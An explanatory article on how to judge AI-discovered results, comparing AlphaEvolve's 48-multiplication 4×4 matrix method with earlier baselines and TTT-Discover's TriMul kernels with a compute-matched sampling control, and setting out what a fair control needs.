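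Standard methods don't always improve on an AI system's result. For an inequality about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, AlphaEvolve lowered the bound from 1.5099 to 1.5032 after Georgiev and colleagues told it about a known optimisation technique. Another researcher, Damek Davis, then tried many optimisation methods on the result and couldn't improve it.

### Which 4×4 record did AlphaEvolve beat?

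A control also needs the right baseline, and people disagreed about which earlier method to compare with AlphaEvolve's matrix result. The school method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, one more than the 48 in AlphaEvolve's method.

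Novikov and colleagues wrote that getting below 49 had been an open problem for 56 years. But Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that also takes 48, as MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out. His trick computes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, part of one entry of the product, from a single mixed multiplication:

> (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) = a₁a₂ + a₁b₁ + b₂a₂ + b₂b₁

Subtracting a₁a₂ and b₂b₁ leaves the two terms needed. Each subtracted product uses entries from only one matrix, so the method can compute it once and reuse it. The four rows of the first matrix and the four columns of the second need two such products each, for a total of 16. Each of the 16 entries in the answer also needs two multiplications that combine entries from both matrices, which adds 32 and brings the total to 48. In 1970, Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

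Winograd's trick works only if b₂a₂ equals a₂b₂, which is true of numbers but not, in general, of matrices. To multiply large matrices quickly, a program divides them into a 4×4 arrangement of blocks, applies the short method to the blocks, and repeats the process inside each block. Because the blocks are themselves matrices, Winograd's and Waksman's methods give wrong answers, while Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's still work. For this use, the right comparison is therefore between AlphaEvolve's method and Strassen's. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes six rounds of this process, which require 49⁶ multiplications with Strassen's method and 48⁶ with AlphaEvolve's, about 12% fewer.

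AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications were therefore a record for methods that can be applied recursively to blocks, but not for multiplying a single pair of 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, which was already possible with 46. Google DeepMind's announcement was more careful than the white paper and said that Strassen's method had been the best known "in this setting". cp4space's *Matrix multiplication update* (2022) had already compared Winograd's 48 with Strassen's 49 and explained the difference, so a literature search would have found it.

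Fewer multiplications don't guarantee a faster program. According to MaplePrimes, AlphaEvolve's method uses 1,264 additions before any simplification, compared with 318 in Strassen's, and the straightforward method is usually fastest in practice because it uses memory well. Davis also objected that AlphaEvolve's original version uses complex numbers. Multiplying two of those takes three ordinary multiplications, so for matrices of ordinary numbers the true count could be anywhere from 50 to 144. This objection no longer applies, because a newer version with 48 multiplications uses only rational numbers. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a method with 47 as an unsolved problem.

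### A faster kernel built from familiar ideas

AlphaEvolve's language model stays the same throughout a run. TTT-Discover, the system Yuksekgonul and colleagues used to produce the graphics-processor routine mentioned earlier, keeps training its model on the one problem it is trying to solve. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts, often starting from its earlier solutions, and learns from the scores. A run costs about $500.

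For each problem, the researchers also took 25,600 independent samples from the same model without any further training, which is as many attempts as TTT-Discover makes. Lower is better on all of these tasks:

| Task | Best human result | Independent samples | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| Inequality about shifted copies | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
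| TriMul on an H100 processor (microseconds) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| TriMul on an A100 processor (microseconds) | 4,532 | 9,220 | 2,198 |

TriMul is an operation used in predicting the shapes of proteins, and the task is to write a fast *kernel* for it, a routine that runs on a graphics processor. On Erdős's problem, independent sampling achieved 41% of TTT-Discover's improvement over the human record and also beat AlphaEvolve's result of 0.380924. On the other tasks, it didn't reach the human record. TTT-Discover's kernels were more than four times as fast as the best from the same number of independent samples, so training on the problem and reusing earlier solutions clearly helped there. The control doesn't show which of the two helped more. It also slightly favors TTT-Discover, because training takes computing that sampling doesn't.

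The gain came from better search, but the contest's organisers had already seen the kernel's strategy in the best human entries. The kernel merges small operations to reduce memory traffic, stores numbers at lower precision, and uses Nvidia's standard library for the largest multiplication. Its lead came mainly from merging some of the more complicated operations, which most people hadn't done. The organisers warned that the lower precision, though within the contest's rules, could cause errors in real use. In a second kernel contest, TTT-Discover didn't beat the best human entry.

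*K-Search* (2026) reports a TriMul kernel that takes 1,030 microseconds on an H100, found by another AI system about a month later.

### What a fair control needs

A comparison at equal compute has to count everything either side uses, including model calls, running candidate programs, training, and earlier runs used to tune the system. Testing several budgets also helps, because the conclusion about simple search can depend on which budget is tested. On Erdős's problem, $20 of independent sampling falls short of the old human record, while 25,600 samples from another model beat AlphaEvolve.

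Both methods should also get the same formulation and the same hints. If the new system comes with a new formulation, the experimenter can test both methods on both formulations, as Gideoni and colleagues did, and use the Shapley value to divide any interaction effect between method and formulation. The solver study changed the formulation and the search method at once, so we can't tell which one produced the better packings.

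Three runs of each system is a small sample, but most headline records come from a single run. Even a finished program needs retesting if a search picked it for its speed. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), the selected TriMul kernel took 1,110.85 microseconds during the search but averaged 1,128.91 over three controlled runs. The average is only 1.6% slower, but that difference is larger than the typical improvement from a late record in the NanoGPT speedrun.

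Researchers should search for prior art before the experiment as well as after it, because prior results determine what the new one has to beat. The search should cover results that hold only under special conditions, like Winograd's, and the latest results from competing systems, which may be only weeks old.

Human work is the hardest input to equalise. Davis asked Google DeepMind to publish the human time, number of attempts and computing behind AlphaEvolve's results, for failures as well as successes. Georgiev and colleagues later described many of the failures and gave a typical preparation time of a few hours. Yet *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts working with AlphaEvolve over many months to find the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. If a simple method is given those rules, its results also benefit from that work.
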